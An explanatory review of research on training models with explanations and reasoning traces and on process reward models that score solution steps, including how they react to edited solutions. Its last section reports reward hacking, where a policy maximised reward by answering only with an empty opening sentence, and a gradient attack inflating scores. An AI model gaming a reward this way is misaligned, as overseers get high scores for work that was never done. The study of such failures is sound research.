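Larger models write better explanations, so having them explain before they answer is more promising. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, using 18 tasks and LLaMA-2-7B, a model about ten times the size of the largest that Ross and colleagues used. The tasks included arithmetic, science exams, sentiment, paraphrase and working out what a pronoun refers to. For each task, they trained one model on about 20,000 questions with answers and another on the same questions with an explanation before each answer. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, and the researchers kept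 only those that led to the right answer.

Accuracy rose by more than 40 percentage points on all four arithmetic datasets and also rose on the science exams, but it fell on 11 of the 18 tasks. Explanations tended to help more on harder tasks. An arithmetic explanation contains intermediate results that the next step depends on, while judging a review's sentiment doesn't involve steps in the same way.

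In three of the tasks where explanations had lowered accuracy, Zhu and colleagues replaced each explanation with meaningless placeholders of about the same length. Accuracy returned to that of the model trained on answers alone, so the harm came from the content of the explanations, not the extra text. They did not run this control on arithmetic, where it would have shown whether the gains also depended on content.

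They also read 100 cases in which the explaining model was wrong and the other model was right. The explanation was illogical in 57, missed the point in 18, and just restated the problem in 23. The answer contradicted the explanation in only the remaining 2. In one example, Jeffrey stays up later than Hunter to watch television because one of them wakes up late, and the model has to say which. It wrote that Jeffrey stays up because "the other person wakes up late", and answered Hunter. The model had learned to write explanations and follow them, which hurt its accuracy when the explanation was bad.

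Explanations had a better effect on reliability, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Zhu and colleagues sampled ten responses to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common answer as the confidence. They then sorted the predictions into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups:

calibration error = Σ (group size / total) · | accuracy of the group − average confidence of the group |

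Training with explanations reduced this calibration error on 12 of the 18 tasks, compared with training on answers alone. The average error fell from 0.51 to 0.06 on the arithmetic datasets and the harder of the two science exams. Improvements in calibration and accuracy were almost perfectly correlated (0.97). Some of this correlation is expected, since an overconfident model becomes better calibrated whenever it becomes more accurate.

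### Training on wrong and scrambled reasoning

Since the start of 2025, several groups have tested more directly how much the content of the reasoning matters, by damaging the reasoning before training models on it. They mostly use traces, which are long texts in which a model tries an approach, checks it, abandons it and tries another before answering. A trace is far longer than any explanation an annotator would write.

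In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) collected 4,618 correct traces for mathematics problems from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the originals and on damaged versions. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 56.7% |
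| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps in random order | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced by steps from other problems | 44.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and that the content of its steps has minimal impact. Their claim about structure is well supported, because putting the steps in random order eliminated the whole gain even though every step was still there.

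The claim about content is too strong. Correct traces added only 9.6 points, so the 3.2 points lost by training on wrong answers are a third of the gain, and replacing 70% of the digits lost nearly half of it. The small differences are also noisy, since removing 20% of the sentences with reflective words did slightly more damage than removing all of them. A trace that ends in a wrong answer may also consist largely of correct steps. When every digit was random, the model became almost unable to do mathematics, so it does copy the content of the traces if the damage is thorough enough.

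In a more extreme experiment, *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) trained models to solve mazes using traces that belong to other mazes. The traces record the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, as it looks for a path, so a program can check whether a trace is valid. They trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 mazes with the right path and either no trace, the correct trace or the trace of a different maze. In an appendix, they repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B, a model with ordinary pretraining, on 50,000 mazes.

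| Model and test mazes | Path only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, same kind as in training | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Small model, mazes with long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Small model, cave-like mazes | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, same kind as in training | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, mazes with long corridors | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
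| Qwen3-8B, cave-like mazes | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |

Swapped traces helped the small model as much as correct ones did, even though they have no connection with the maze it is solving and the traces it learned to write were never valid. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the swapped share grew. They suggest that a model needs the traces to be consistent, not meaningful. The extra text may simply give the model more steps of computation before it has to commit to a path.

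They describe the Qwen3-8B results as largely consistent with this, because swapped traces raised accuracy far above the 1.3% that the model scored before this training. Training on paths alone is a better comparison, and swapped traces gave essentially no benefit over it on any kind of maze. Correct traces raised accuracy by about 21 points over paths alone on the mazes with long corridors, but lowered it on the cave-like ones. So the content of the traces did matter for new kinds of problem in a pretrained model, though it didn't always help.

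*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with two of the same authors, found something similar in arithmetic. The researchers trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems that need up to 15 operations, and tested them on problems with up to 23. Models trained on traces swapped between problems scored 82% on problems with up to 15 operations, compared with 100% for models trained on correct traces. Most of that 82% came from short problems, which a model may be able to solve without any written working. The models trained on swapped traces scored only 20% at 15 operations and 17% at 23, while those trained on correct traces still scored 58% at 23. A model that always answered zero would have scored about 15%.

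When Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the tokens in only a tenth of the text, the model did as well as with clean traces, even on the longest problems (60% against 58%). Yet none of the traces it wrote passed the checks. A model can evidently learn to solve problems from damaged traces and still reproduce the damage in its own writing. When 30% of the text was scrambled, accuracy on the longest problems fell to 28%.

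Other recent work also suggests that models can learn from traces with wrong answers. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes separate training runs on about 22,000 traces with correct answers and 26,000 with incorrect ones. The incorrect traces produced most of the improvement in mathematics that the correct ones did, and average scores in science, coding and general reasoning were nearly identical. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) uses a design that could help explain why. It varies errors in the trace and the answer separately, so some sound traces end in a wrong answer and some flawed traces end in the right one. It also varies the type of error, whether the error comes early or late, and the share of corrupted examples, for a total of 361 training conditions.

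### How much of this applies to human writing

Nearly all of these traces came from a reasoning model, a search algorithm or a program that generates problems, rather than from a person. A model produces a trace while working toward an answer, often over thousands of tokens, whereas an annotator usually writes a sentence or two to justify an answer already chosen.

The finding that swapped traces can help should therefore not be applied to datasets like e-SNLI. If irrelevant traces help by letting the model do more computation before it answers, explanations that come after the answer cannot help in that way, and Ross and colleagues found that irrelevant explanations did harm. Still, a model can become more accurate after training on reasons, whoever wrote them, without having learned anything from their content. To rule this out, researchers need to compare the results with those from training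 on answers alone and from training on mismatched reasons.

Models can also learn less from human-written solutions than from machine-written ones for reasons unrelated to the quality of the reasoning. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained models on competition mathematics solutions written by humans and by a stronger model, including a machine-written set in which every final answer was wrong. With the human solutions, Gemma-2-2B reached 17% and Llama-3.1-8B reached 19%, the same as they scored without this training when given four worked examples in the prompt. With machine-written solutions, both models reached 23%, and Gemma scored higher even with the wrong-answer set than with the human solutions. These figures are the best test scores at any point in training, which inflates the results for every training condition.

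Chandra and colleagues attribute the difference partly to style. At the start of training, the models predicted the human solutions less accurately, which suggests that these solutions were further from the way the models write. Training on the human solutions worked better after a language model had paraphrased them. Correctness still mattered on a harder task, which requires combining given numbers to reach a target. On that task, models trained on solutions with right answers scored 34% to 38%, while those trained on solutions with wrong answers scored 16% to 21%.

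Disappointing results from training on human explanations may therefore be due to their wording more than their reasons. Researchers could test this by having a model paraphrase both the real explanations and a shuffled set before training, so that the two sets differ only in whether the explanations fit the question.

The text that trains a model best may be hard for people to follow. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), a study of question answering, models learned most from the long traces of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Readers found those traces the least interpretable of the types they saw, and rated the mental effort of following them 4.59 out of 5. Shorter traces that broke each problem into clear steps were much easier to follow, but models trained on them were less accurate.

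## Human step labels in mathematics: PRM800K

One difficulty with human explanations is that people phrase their reasoning differently from models. Step labels avoid this because a model writes the solution and people only mark its steps. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI built PRM800K this way in 2023, and many later experiments on step labels train on it or compare against it.

### How annotators labelled the steps

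A version of GPT-4 wrote step-by-step solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Before the main round of labelling, annotators had to label 30 test questions and match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers kept inserting check questions afterwards and removed annotators whose work got worse. Annotators saw the correct final answer, which could help them notice their own misunderstandings, but not a worked solution, because it might have biased them toward one method.

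The instructions defined a neutral step as one that is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step also had to move the solution forward. Every other step was negative, including one whose only fault was a leap that was hard to check.

For about 95% of the data, labellers stopped at the first negative step. This took about as much work as judging whole solutions, since a labeller who doesn't have the answer judges a solution by looking for its first mistake.

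Lightman and colleagues also chose which solutions to show annotators. In each of ten rounds, they ranked new solutions with their best process reward model so far and picked the highest-scoring ones that reached a wrong answer. The model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each, so labeling these solutions was more useful than labeling obvious mistakes. In a simulation with smaller models, choosing solutions in a similar way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient. The final training set has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

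### From step labels to a solution score

Most process reward models trained on this data treat neutral steps as correct, which leaves two kinds of label. If p is the model's probability that a step is correct, and y is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a faulty one, the loss on that step is

loss = − y · log p − (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

A solution's score is the product of these probabilities, so one doubtful step is enough to make the whole score low. For example, three steps with probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.30 give a score of 0.28.

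Multiplying step scores also penalises longer solutions. Ten steps scored 0.97 each give a solution score of 0.74, while twenty give 0.54. The arithmetic alone makes length an unlisted cue, whatever the annotators thought of long solutions. Using the lowest step score avoids this and worked almost as well (77.6% against 78.2% in the test below).

In that test, the process reward model picked one of up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, and its pick had the right answer 78.2% of the time. On more than 200 recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 solutions to choose from, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

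The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models and identical solutions, which the large process reward model labeled in place of human annotators. Supervising steps worked better than supervising answers at every training set size. The researchers attributed this to easier credit assignment.

They also argued that supervising steps is safer, since it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. Their experiments support the claim about accuracy but provide little evidence about safety. They never used the reward model to train a policy, and they graded each chosen solution by its final answer, so a right answer reached by bad reasoning counted as a success.

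### Human labels against two cheaper kinds

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can find faulty steps in 3,400 solutions written by twelve open models. The problems come from GSM8K (primary-school word problems), MATH, and two harder sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematics marked the earliest error in each solution or marked the solution as correct. The researchers kept a solution only if three annotators, out of at most five, agreed on the label, and they discarded about 30% of solutions. Even among the faulty solutions they kept, the first three annotators had all agreed on only 67% of those from GSM8K and 48% from Omni-MATH.

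A model is counted as correct on a faulty solution only if it identifies the earliest faulty step. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a model cannot score well by accepting or rejecting every solution.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used this benchmark to compare step labels from PRM800K, from a larger language model that judged each step, and from Monte Carlo estimation. In Monte Carlo estimation, a model continues the solution from a given step several times, and the step's label depends on how often it reaches the right answer. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on each source, and also on Math-Shepherd, an older public set of Monte Carlo labels. Each model then picked one of eight solutions to each problem. The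 last column of the table shows how often the chosen solution had the right answer, averaged over seven sets of problems.

| Source of step labels | Training samples | Average F1 on ProcessBench | Right answers, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Another model's judgment | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Monte Carlo estimation | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
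| Monte Carlo estimation (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |

Human labels were clearly best for finding errors, even with less than a third as many samples as the two larger sets. They had no such advantage for picking right answers: the differences were small, and none of the four models beat a simple majority vote (66.2%). Most earlier work had looked only at picking right answers (the last column), and that result alone would suggest that human labels were not worth paying for.

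The two sets of 860,000 contain the same solutions, so the gap between them must come from the labels. PRM800K contains different solutions. GPT-4 wrote them, and Lightman and colleagues selected them for their convincing mistakes, so some of the advantage of the human labels may be due to that selection. On the other hand, Qwen models wrote the solutions in the other two sets and many of those in ProcessBench, which should have favoured the automatic labels.

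### Why sampled continuations teach a forecast

Zhang and colleagues had a model complete each solution eight times from the step in question, and labelled the step correct if any of the eight reached the right answer. If the model has a 10% chance of success from a step, this method labels the step faulty 43% of the time (0.9⁸, the chance that all eight attempts fail) and correct 57% of the time. This is true whether the step is a sound start on a hard problem or a mistake that the model sometimes corrects later. The label measures the model's chance of success, which depends on the difficulty of the problem and the skill of the model as well as on the step.

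A model trained on such labels should therefore reject a larger share of correct solutions when problems are harder, and the one trained on 860,000 Monte Carlo samples did. It accepted 91% of correct solutions to GSM8K problems but only 41% of correct solutions to OlympiadBench problems, while the model trained on PRM800K accepted 87% of the OlympiadBench ones. The Math-Shepherd model, also trained on Monte Carlo labels, failed in a different way. It accepted 94% of correct OlympiadBench solutions but located the error in only 7% of faulty ones.

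If a score is a forecast, the last one is the most informative, because the solution by then includes the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on Monte Carlo labels chose better solutions when they used the last step's score instead of the product or minimum of all the step scores. Models trained on human labels or another model's judgments did better with the product or minimum.

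Zhang and colleagues also looked at where several public process reward models gave their lowest score. In four of them (two versions of EurusPRM, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B), the lowest score was on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. Since the lowest score largely determines the product of the step scores, these models were largely judging final answers. This evidence is only suggestive, because a wrong final answer deserves a low score, and they don't report the same figure for the model trained on PRM800K.

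Solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step provide a better test, because judging them by the answer gives the opposite verdict from judging them by the reasoning. They are common on hard problems. In ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues found faulty steps in 3.5% of the right-answer solutions to GSM8K problems and 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH problems. The next table, calculated from figures that Zhang and colleagues report, compares how often two models built on the same base model located the error when the final answer was wrong and when it was right.

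| Problems | PRM800K labels: answer wrong / right | Math-Shepherd labels: answer wrong / right |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 48% / 50% | 21% / 10% |
| OlympiadBench | 37% / 32% | 8% / 4% |
| Omni-MATH | 31% / 28% | 5% / 1% |

When the final answer was right, the model trained on human labels was only slightly worse at finding errors, while the other model's success rate on MATH fell by about half. On the two harder sets, the other model found too few errors for the size of its drop to mean much. Errors that leave the answer intact may also be subtler than others, which would make the small drops in the human-label column more impressive. This is fairly good evidence that human step labels can stop a model from relying on one cue, the final answer.

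Models can also learn to locate faulty steps without human labels. Zhang and colleagues kept only the automatic labels where Monte Carlo estimation and the judging model agreed on the location of the error. They used about 1.5 million such samples to train Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which reached an average F1 of 73.5 and located the error in 68% of the faulty MATH solutions with right answers. Labels can also come from software that checks logic mechanically, and these, like human labels, concern the step itself rather than what might follow from it. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, FOVER, which uses the tools Z3 and Isabelle. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) lists training on such labels as a recent alternative to human annotation.

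### The errors that the trained model missed

The model trained on PRM800K located errors less often as the problems got harder. It found the error in 53.1% of faulty GSM8K solutions, 48.0% of those from MATH, 35.7% of those from OlympiadBench and 29.8% of those from Omni-MATH. Its accuracy on correct solutions fell much less, from 95% to 86%.

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, trace this leniency partly to the make-up of the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the solutions are. Both figures largely reflect how Lightman and colleagues collected the data. They looked for solutions with wrong answers, which explains the low share of correct solutions. In the small first phase, before they selected this way, 85.1% of solutions were correct. Because annotators stopped at the first mistake, a solution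 that goes wrong at step eight contributes seven acceptable steps and one faulty one.

The high share of steps labelled right could make a model lenient. When a model cannot tell whether a step is right, it minimises its loss by predicting the overall frequency of right steps, about 0.73, so the step passes. The probability falls below one half only if the evidence in the step favours "faulty" by more than 2.7 to 1.

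Agrawal and colleagues measure leniency with PRMBench, a set of 6,216 problems with 83,456 step labels. Song, Su and colleagues (*PRMBench*, 2025) made most of the set by having GPT-4o put errors into correct solutions from PRM800K. The training labels in the next table come from descriptions in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) and from the work of Zhang and colleagues.

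| Model | Source of its step labels | Correct steps accepted | Faulty steps rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | human (PRM800K) | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | automatic (two methods in agreement) | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | model-written checks, filtered against human labels | 83.3% | 50.9% |
| GenPRM-7B | automatic estimates of progress | 52.3% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | none (general model with instructions) | 82.9% | 58.2% |

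These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures do not show how well the best models of late 2026 would do. The figures also do not show that human labels alone explain leniency, because the most lenient model learned from PRM800K but the next most lenient learned from automatic labels. Zhang and colleagues had discarded all steps after the first error too, so their data probably has a similar imbalance. GenPRM-7B is too strict and rejects almost half of the correct steps, although Agrawal and colleagues write that existing models consistently label too many steps as correct.

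The leniency also comes partly from a disagreement about what counts as an error. Nearly a quarter of the PRMBench problems test for redundant or circular steps. The PRM800K instructions tell annotators to label a step neutral if it is correct but makes no progress, and most models trained on those labels learn to accept such steps. A model that accepts a redundant or circular step may therefore be following its annotators, even though PRMBench counts this as a mistake.

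### Training on pairs of steps

Agrawal and colleagues propose a remedy, PRISM, which replaces the separate verdict on each step with a comparison. Each pair has the same problem and opening steps, followed by a good next step in one version and a bad one in the other. PRISM trains the model on these pairs with the loss that scalar reward models use on pairs of whole answers. This removes the imbalance between good and bad steps, so the model can no longer reduce its loss by rating every step highly.

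PRM800K yielded only about 26,000 such pairs. To get more, Agrawal and colleagues used later steps from the same solution as bad next steps, which brought the total to about 220,000. They dropped pairs in which the model scored the bad step higher, and trained on the rest in order of difficulty.

Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the full method cut the share of faulty steps that the model accepts on PRMBench (false positives) from 69.3% to 47.1%. Comparison alone, on a smaller set of pairs, lowered it to 61.1%. Ordinary training on the enlarged data lowered it only to 67.0%, so the change of loss clearly mattered. The full method also raised the share of correct steps that the model rejects from 4.3% to 12.7%. Agrawal and colleagues accept this because a wrongly accepted step can steer a search or a policy toward bad reasoning, whereas a wrongly rejected one mainly slows it down.

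It is less clear that the model got better at recognising false mathematics. Many of the added "bad" steps are true but come too early. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of writing down the roots of an equation before simplifying it. Training on such pairs teaches a model to reject steps that are out of place, which fits the detailed PRMBench results. The score for redundant and circular steps rose from 52.1 to 59.7 by the last round of training, while the score for soundness, which covers false statements and contradictions, was 71.0 both before and after.

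The ProcessBench results support the same conclusion, although the paper's summary reports improved F1 on both benchmarks. On OlympiadBench problems, the model became stricter after three rounds but no better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. It located 58.5% of errors, up from 54.6%, but accepted only 72.6% of correct solutions, down from 85.5%, and its F1 fell from 66.7 to 64.8. Scores on the other three sets changed by about one point or less.

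### Fluency or weak ability?

Agrawal and colleagues say that lenient models reward fluency and local plausibility more than correctness. If so, the models have replaced the annotators' standard with an unlisted cue. But these experiments did not vary the fluency of the steps, and a simpler possible explanation for the missed errors is that the model could not do the mathematics.

When a process reward model accepts a wrong step, it is hard to tell whether the model relied on the writing or checked the mathematics and made an error. The original process reward model, for example, accepted a faulty solution to a problem in which Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The solution counts five ways to exchange balls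 of the same colour, one for each colour, and arrives at 1/6. But Bob has two balls of the colour that Alice gave him and can return either, so there are ten ways and the answer is 1/3. The faulty sentence reads well, so a model that relied on good prose would accept it, but so would a model that checked the counting and missed Bob's second ball.

Several of the results above suggest that weak mathematical ability is at least a large part of why the model misses errors. The PRM800K model missed more errors as the problems got harder, although nothing suggests that the faulty solutions also became more fluent. The expert annotators also had trouble with hard problems. Because the labels are skewed towards correct steps, a model that can't tell whether a step is correct tends to accept it, even if style has no influence.

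The starting model and the details of training also matter a lot. Pala and colleagues list four models trained on PRM800K whose average F1 on ProcessBench ranges from 38.4 to 65.2. Their own model scored highest. It has the same base model as the one that scored 56.5, but it treats neutral steps as less than fully correct, and another model had filtered some of its labels. Such large differences among models trained on the same human labels suggest that a low score often reflects what a model can do or how it was trained, rather than what the labels contain.

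Pala and colleagues also tried adding something closer to a reason, the type of error. They had a language model sort the faulty steps in PRM800K into mathematical errors and inconsistencies with earlier steps, and trained their process reward model to predict the error type before scoring the step. With PRM800K alone, this raised the average F1 only from 64.9 to 65.2. When they added 55,000 automatically labelled solutions, it rose more, from 67.6 to 69.5. These categories are much cruder than written reasons and no annotator supplied them, so the small gain is weak evidence of how much human explanations of the errors might have helped.

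None of this rules out reliance on fluency. A model that cannot follow the mathematics may well score a step by how it is written. Testing this requires a different kind of experiment, in which researchers rewrite a step without changing its mathematics, or break the mathematics while barely changing the wording, and see which edit changes the score.

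## Edited solutions: what do step-scoring models respond to?

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, give the example of Jeff, who works 3 miles from home and walks there and back 5 times a week. A solution begins by saying that he walks 3 + 3 = 6 miles a day. If someone rewords that as "he covers 6 miles each day", the solution is still correct and its score should stay the same. If someone changes the question so that Jeff works 8 miles away, the solution is now wrong and its score should fall. With R for the score, the quantity of interest is

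ΔR = R(edited) − R(original)

It should be close to zero for the rewording and well below zero for the new distance.

If a model's score doesn't fall when an edit introduces a mathematical error, the model may again only be too weak to detect the error. Weak ability explains much less well why a score would change when only the style is edited, so style edits test more directly whether a model relies on how a step is written.

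How serious an edit looks also depends on how researchers combine the step scores. The same edit can look harmless if they take the lowest score and serious if they take the average.

### Removing or swapping the question

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) kept the solutions unchanged but removed the question, replaced it with a different one, or replaced the original question's numbers with random ones. In other tests, they cut steps from the solution. Removing the question changed the scores of a small Skywork process reward model least. Changing the numbers changed them much more, especially on primary-school word problems. The paper reports the size of each change but not its direction, so these results don't show how often a score moved the wrong way.

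They also used the scores to choose among several solutions to the same problem. The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen solutions on four sets of problems. The two Skywork models scored solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the RLHFlow model scored solutions from Llama-3.2-1B, a much weaker model.

| What the reward model saw | Skywork-1.5B, best of 16 | Skywork-7B, best of 16 | RLHFlow-8B, best of 8 |
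|---|---|---|---|
| (no selection) | 64.4% | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 67.4% | 33.0% |
| Solution without the question | 66.1% | 67.2% | 31.1% |
| First half of the steps removed | 65.5% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| Second half of the steps removed | 64.6% | 64.5% | 29.7% |
| Solution with a different question | 65.4% | 64.7% | 23.2% |

With Skywork-1.5B, removing the question lowered the result by only 0.4 points, but choosing among 16 solutions had added only 2.1 points. On two of the four sets, the model chose slightly better without the question. There was more room for a difference with RLHFlow, where selection added 8.2 points and removing the question eliminated 1.9 of them, or nearly a quarter.

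Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a solution is internally consistent and do not really understand the problem. A simpler explanation is that solutions usually restate their problem. Anyone who reads that Jeff walks 3 miles to work and 3 miles back can check the addition without seeing the question. But they can't catch a solution that misreads the question and then solves the wrong problem correctly. A weak model presumably makes that mistake more often, which would explain why removing the question mattered more for Llama's solutions. Researchers could test this by removing the restatements from the solutions and repeating the experiment.

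The results for swapped questions also look better for the models than Xu and colleagues suggest. If every candidate answers some other question, all are wrong, and even a perfect judge has no basis for choosing between them. Its choices should be about as accurate as no selection, and two of the three models came close to that level.

### Eight edits, two models

Tiwari and colleagues built a benchmark, PRM-BiasBench, by having GPT-4o make eight kinds of edits to solutions and questions from ProcessBench. They tested two models, using the lowest step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and the last step score from Skywork-7B. Scores run from 0 to 1.

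| Edit | Qwen, average ΔR | Skywork, average ΔR |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the steps wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make the steps more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Swap the question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the question's numbers | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |

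The top four rows are encouraging because changes in wording or wordiness had little effect on either model's scores. The models differ most on false assumptions. In one example, GPT-4o added "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" to a step that gave no grounds for it. Qwen's score usually fell sharply after such an edit, while Skywork's barely fell.

Skywork's developers trained it to estimate the chance of success, which helps explain its response. A stray assumption that no later step uses doesn't change the final answer. Changing the question's numbers makes the answer wrong, and Skywork's score did fall by 0.45. Qwen's developers trained it to find the first error, and taking its lowest step score means one bad step can give the whole solution a low score. Some of the difference between the models therefore comes from their training targets and the scoring rule.

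The paper's results on swapped questions are inconsistent. According to the main text, Skywork reliably gives a lower score when the question is swapped, with a typical drop of about 0.8, while Qwen mostly does not. But in the paper's table of averages, Qwen's score falls further than Skywork's. It is therefore unclear which model is worse at detecting that a solution belongs to another problem.

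Tiwari and colleagues may also understate how well the models detect broken logic. ProcessBench contains many faulty solutions, and a score that starts near zero can't fall much further. GPT-4o checked all the edits, but the researchers read only those that moved the score by more than 0.5. If an edit left the logic intact and GPT-4o didn't notice, the unchanged score would count against the model even though it was correct.

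### Padding, reordering and confident phrases

Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, made larger changes to the structure of solutions. Llama-3-70B wrote five solutions to each of 1,000 problems, and in half of them it planted an error near the middle. After removing unusable cases, the researchers had 4,687 solutions. They then made three kinds of edit that should not affect correctness:

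- padding, which inserts steps that restate what the solution has already established
- reordering, which moves steps that don't depend on each other
- confident phrases, which put words like "clearly" or "trivially" in front of steps

The middle columns of the table give the share of solutions whose score rose by more than 10% after each edit. The last column gives the correlation between a solution's score and whether its final answer is right, for the original, padded and reordered solutions.

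| Model | Padding | Reordering | Confident phrases | Correlation: original / padded / reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% | 0.38 / 0.25 / 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% | 0.43 / 0.35 / 0.40 |
| RLHFlow | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 0.10 / 0.16 / 0.11 |
| Skywork | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% | 0.41 / 0.36 / 0.30 |
| DeepSeek | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% | 0.40 / 0.30 / 0.35 |

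RLHFlow looks robust, but its scores had little to do with correctness even before the edits.

Qwen's 47.6% seems to clash with the finding that wordier steps left its score alone. The scoring rule probably accounts for much of the difference. Shihab and colleagues averaged the step scores for all five models. If a solution has k steps and someone inserts m more, its average changes by

m / (k + m) · (average score of the inserted steps − average score of the original steps)

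Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, for an average of 0.6. Adding two restatements that score 0.9 each raises the average to 0.7, even though every step is scored correctly. A true restatement deserves a high score, and the two doubtful steps still score 0.3. The lowest score stays at 0.3, and the product of the scores falls. Zhang and colleagues, who developed this Qwen model, multiply its step scores, and padding can't raise a product unless it also raises the scores of the original steps. The 47.6% is good evidence against averaging, but much weaker evidence that the model itself favors padding.

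The 10% threshold is relative, too, so a rise from 0.10 to 0.12 counts as inflation.

Score changes after reordering are harder to explain away, because reordering leaves the number of steps the same. Math-Shepherd and Skywork were the most sensitive to it. Both were built to predict eventual success, and their predictions may depend on how far along a solution seems to be. Some of the change may also be justified. Three annotators checked 500 of the edited solutions and found damaged reasoning in 11.3% of the reordered ones, compared with 3.6% for padding and 1.1% for confident phrases. The researchers removed the damaged solutions they found, but people never checked most of the edited solutions.

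Confident phrases, the purest test of tone, had the smallest effect on four of the five models. They lowered the correlation with correctness by 0.02 at most.

For comparison, Shihab and colleagues asked an ordinary chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to judge each solution as a whole. No edit lowered its correlation by more than 0.014. But the model could only answer 0 or 1, which hides any change too small to switch its answer.

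### Training a policy on the scores

A scoring model's weakness that rarely matters in ordinary solutions can matter a great deal once a policy is trained on its scores, because training reinforces whatever raises the reward. Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, with a process reward model's score as the only reward. They report rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but results differed between the two reward models they used. With Skywork-1.5B, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With the Qwen reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step.", which contains no error, so no step gets a low score.

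To find out how much of the Skywork gain came from style, they reworded the trained policy's solutions to problems from AIME 2025 and scored them again. The average reward was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training, and 0.472 once the trained policy's solutions had been reworded. They attributed to style the part of the gain that rewording removed:

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 = 43%

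This figure is rough because the untrained policy's solutions weren't also reworded, which would have shown how much rewording lowers the score in general. The other 57% doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, since rewording can preserve features such as the number of steps, and the policy still got almost every problem wrong.

The drop of 0.169 is more informative than the percentage, because rewording ordinary solutions had lowered the larger Skywork model's score by only 0.02. If the smaller model behaves similarly on ordinary solutions, training produced score-raising stylistic features that the edit tests had missed. Passing an edit test on ordinary solutions is therefore weak evidence that a score is safe to train against. A gradient-based attack also inflated Skywork-1.5B's scores for flawed solutions, but was much less effective on the two larger models.

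The low accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because AIME problems may be too hard for a policy this small, and Tiwari and colleagues did not train another copy on correct answers for comparison.

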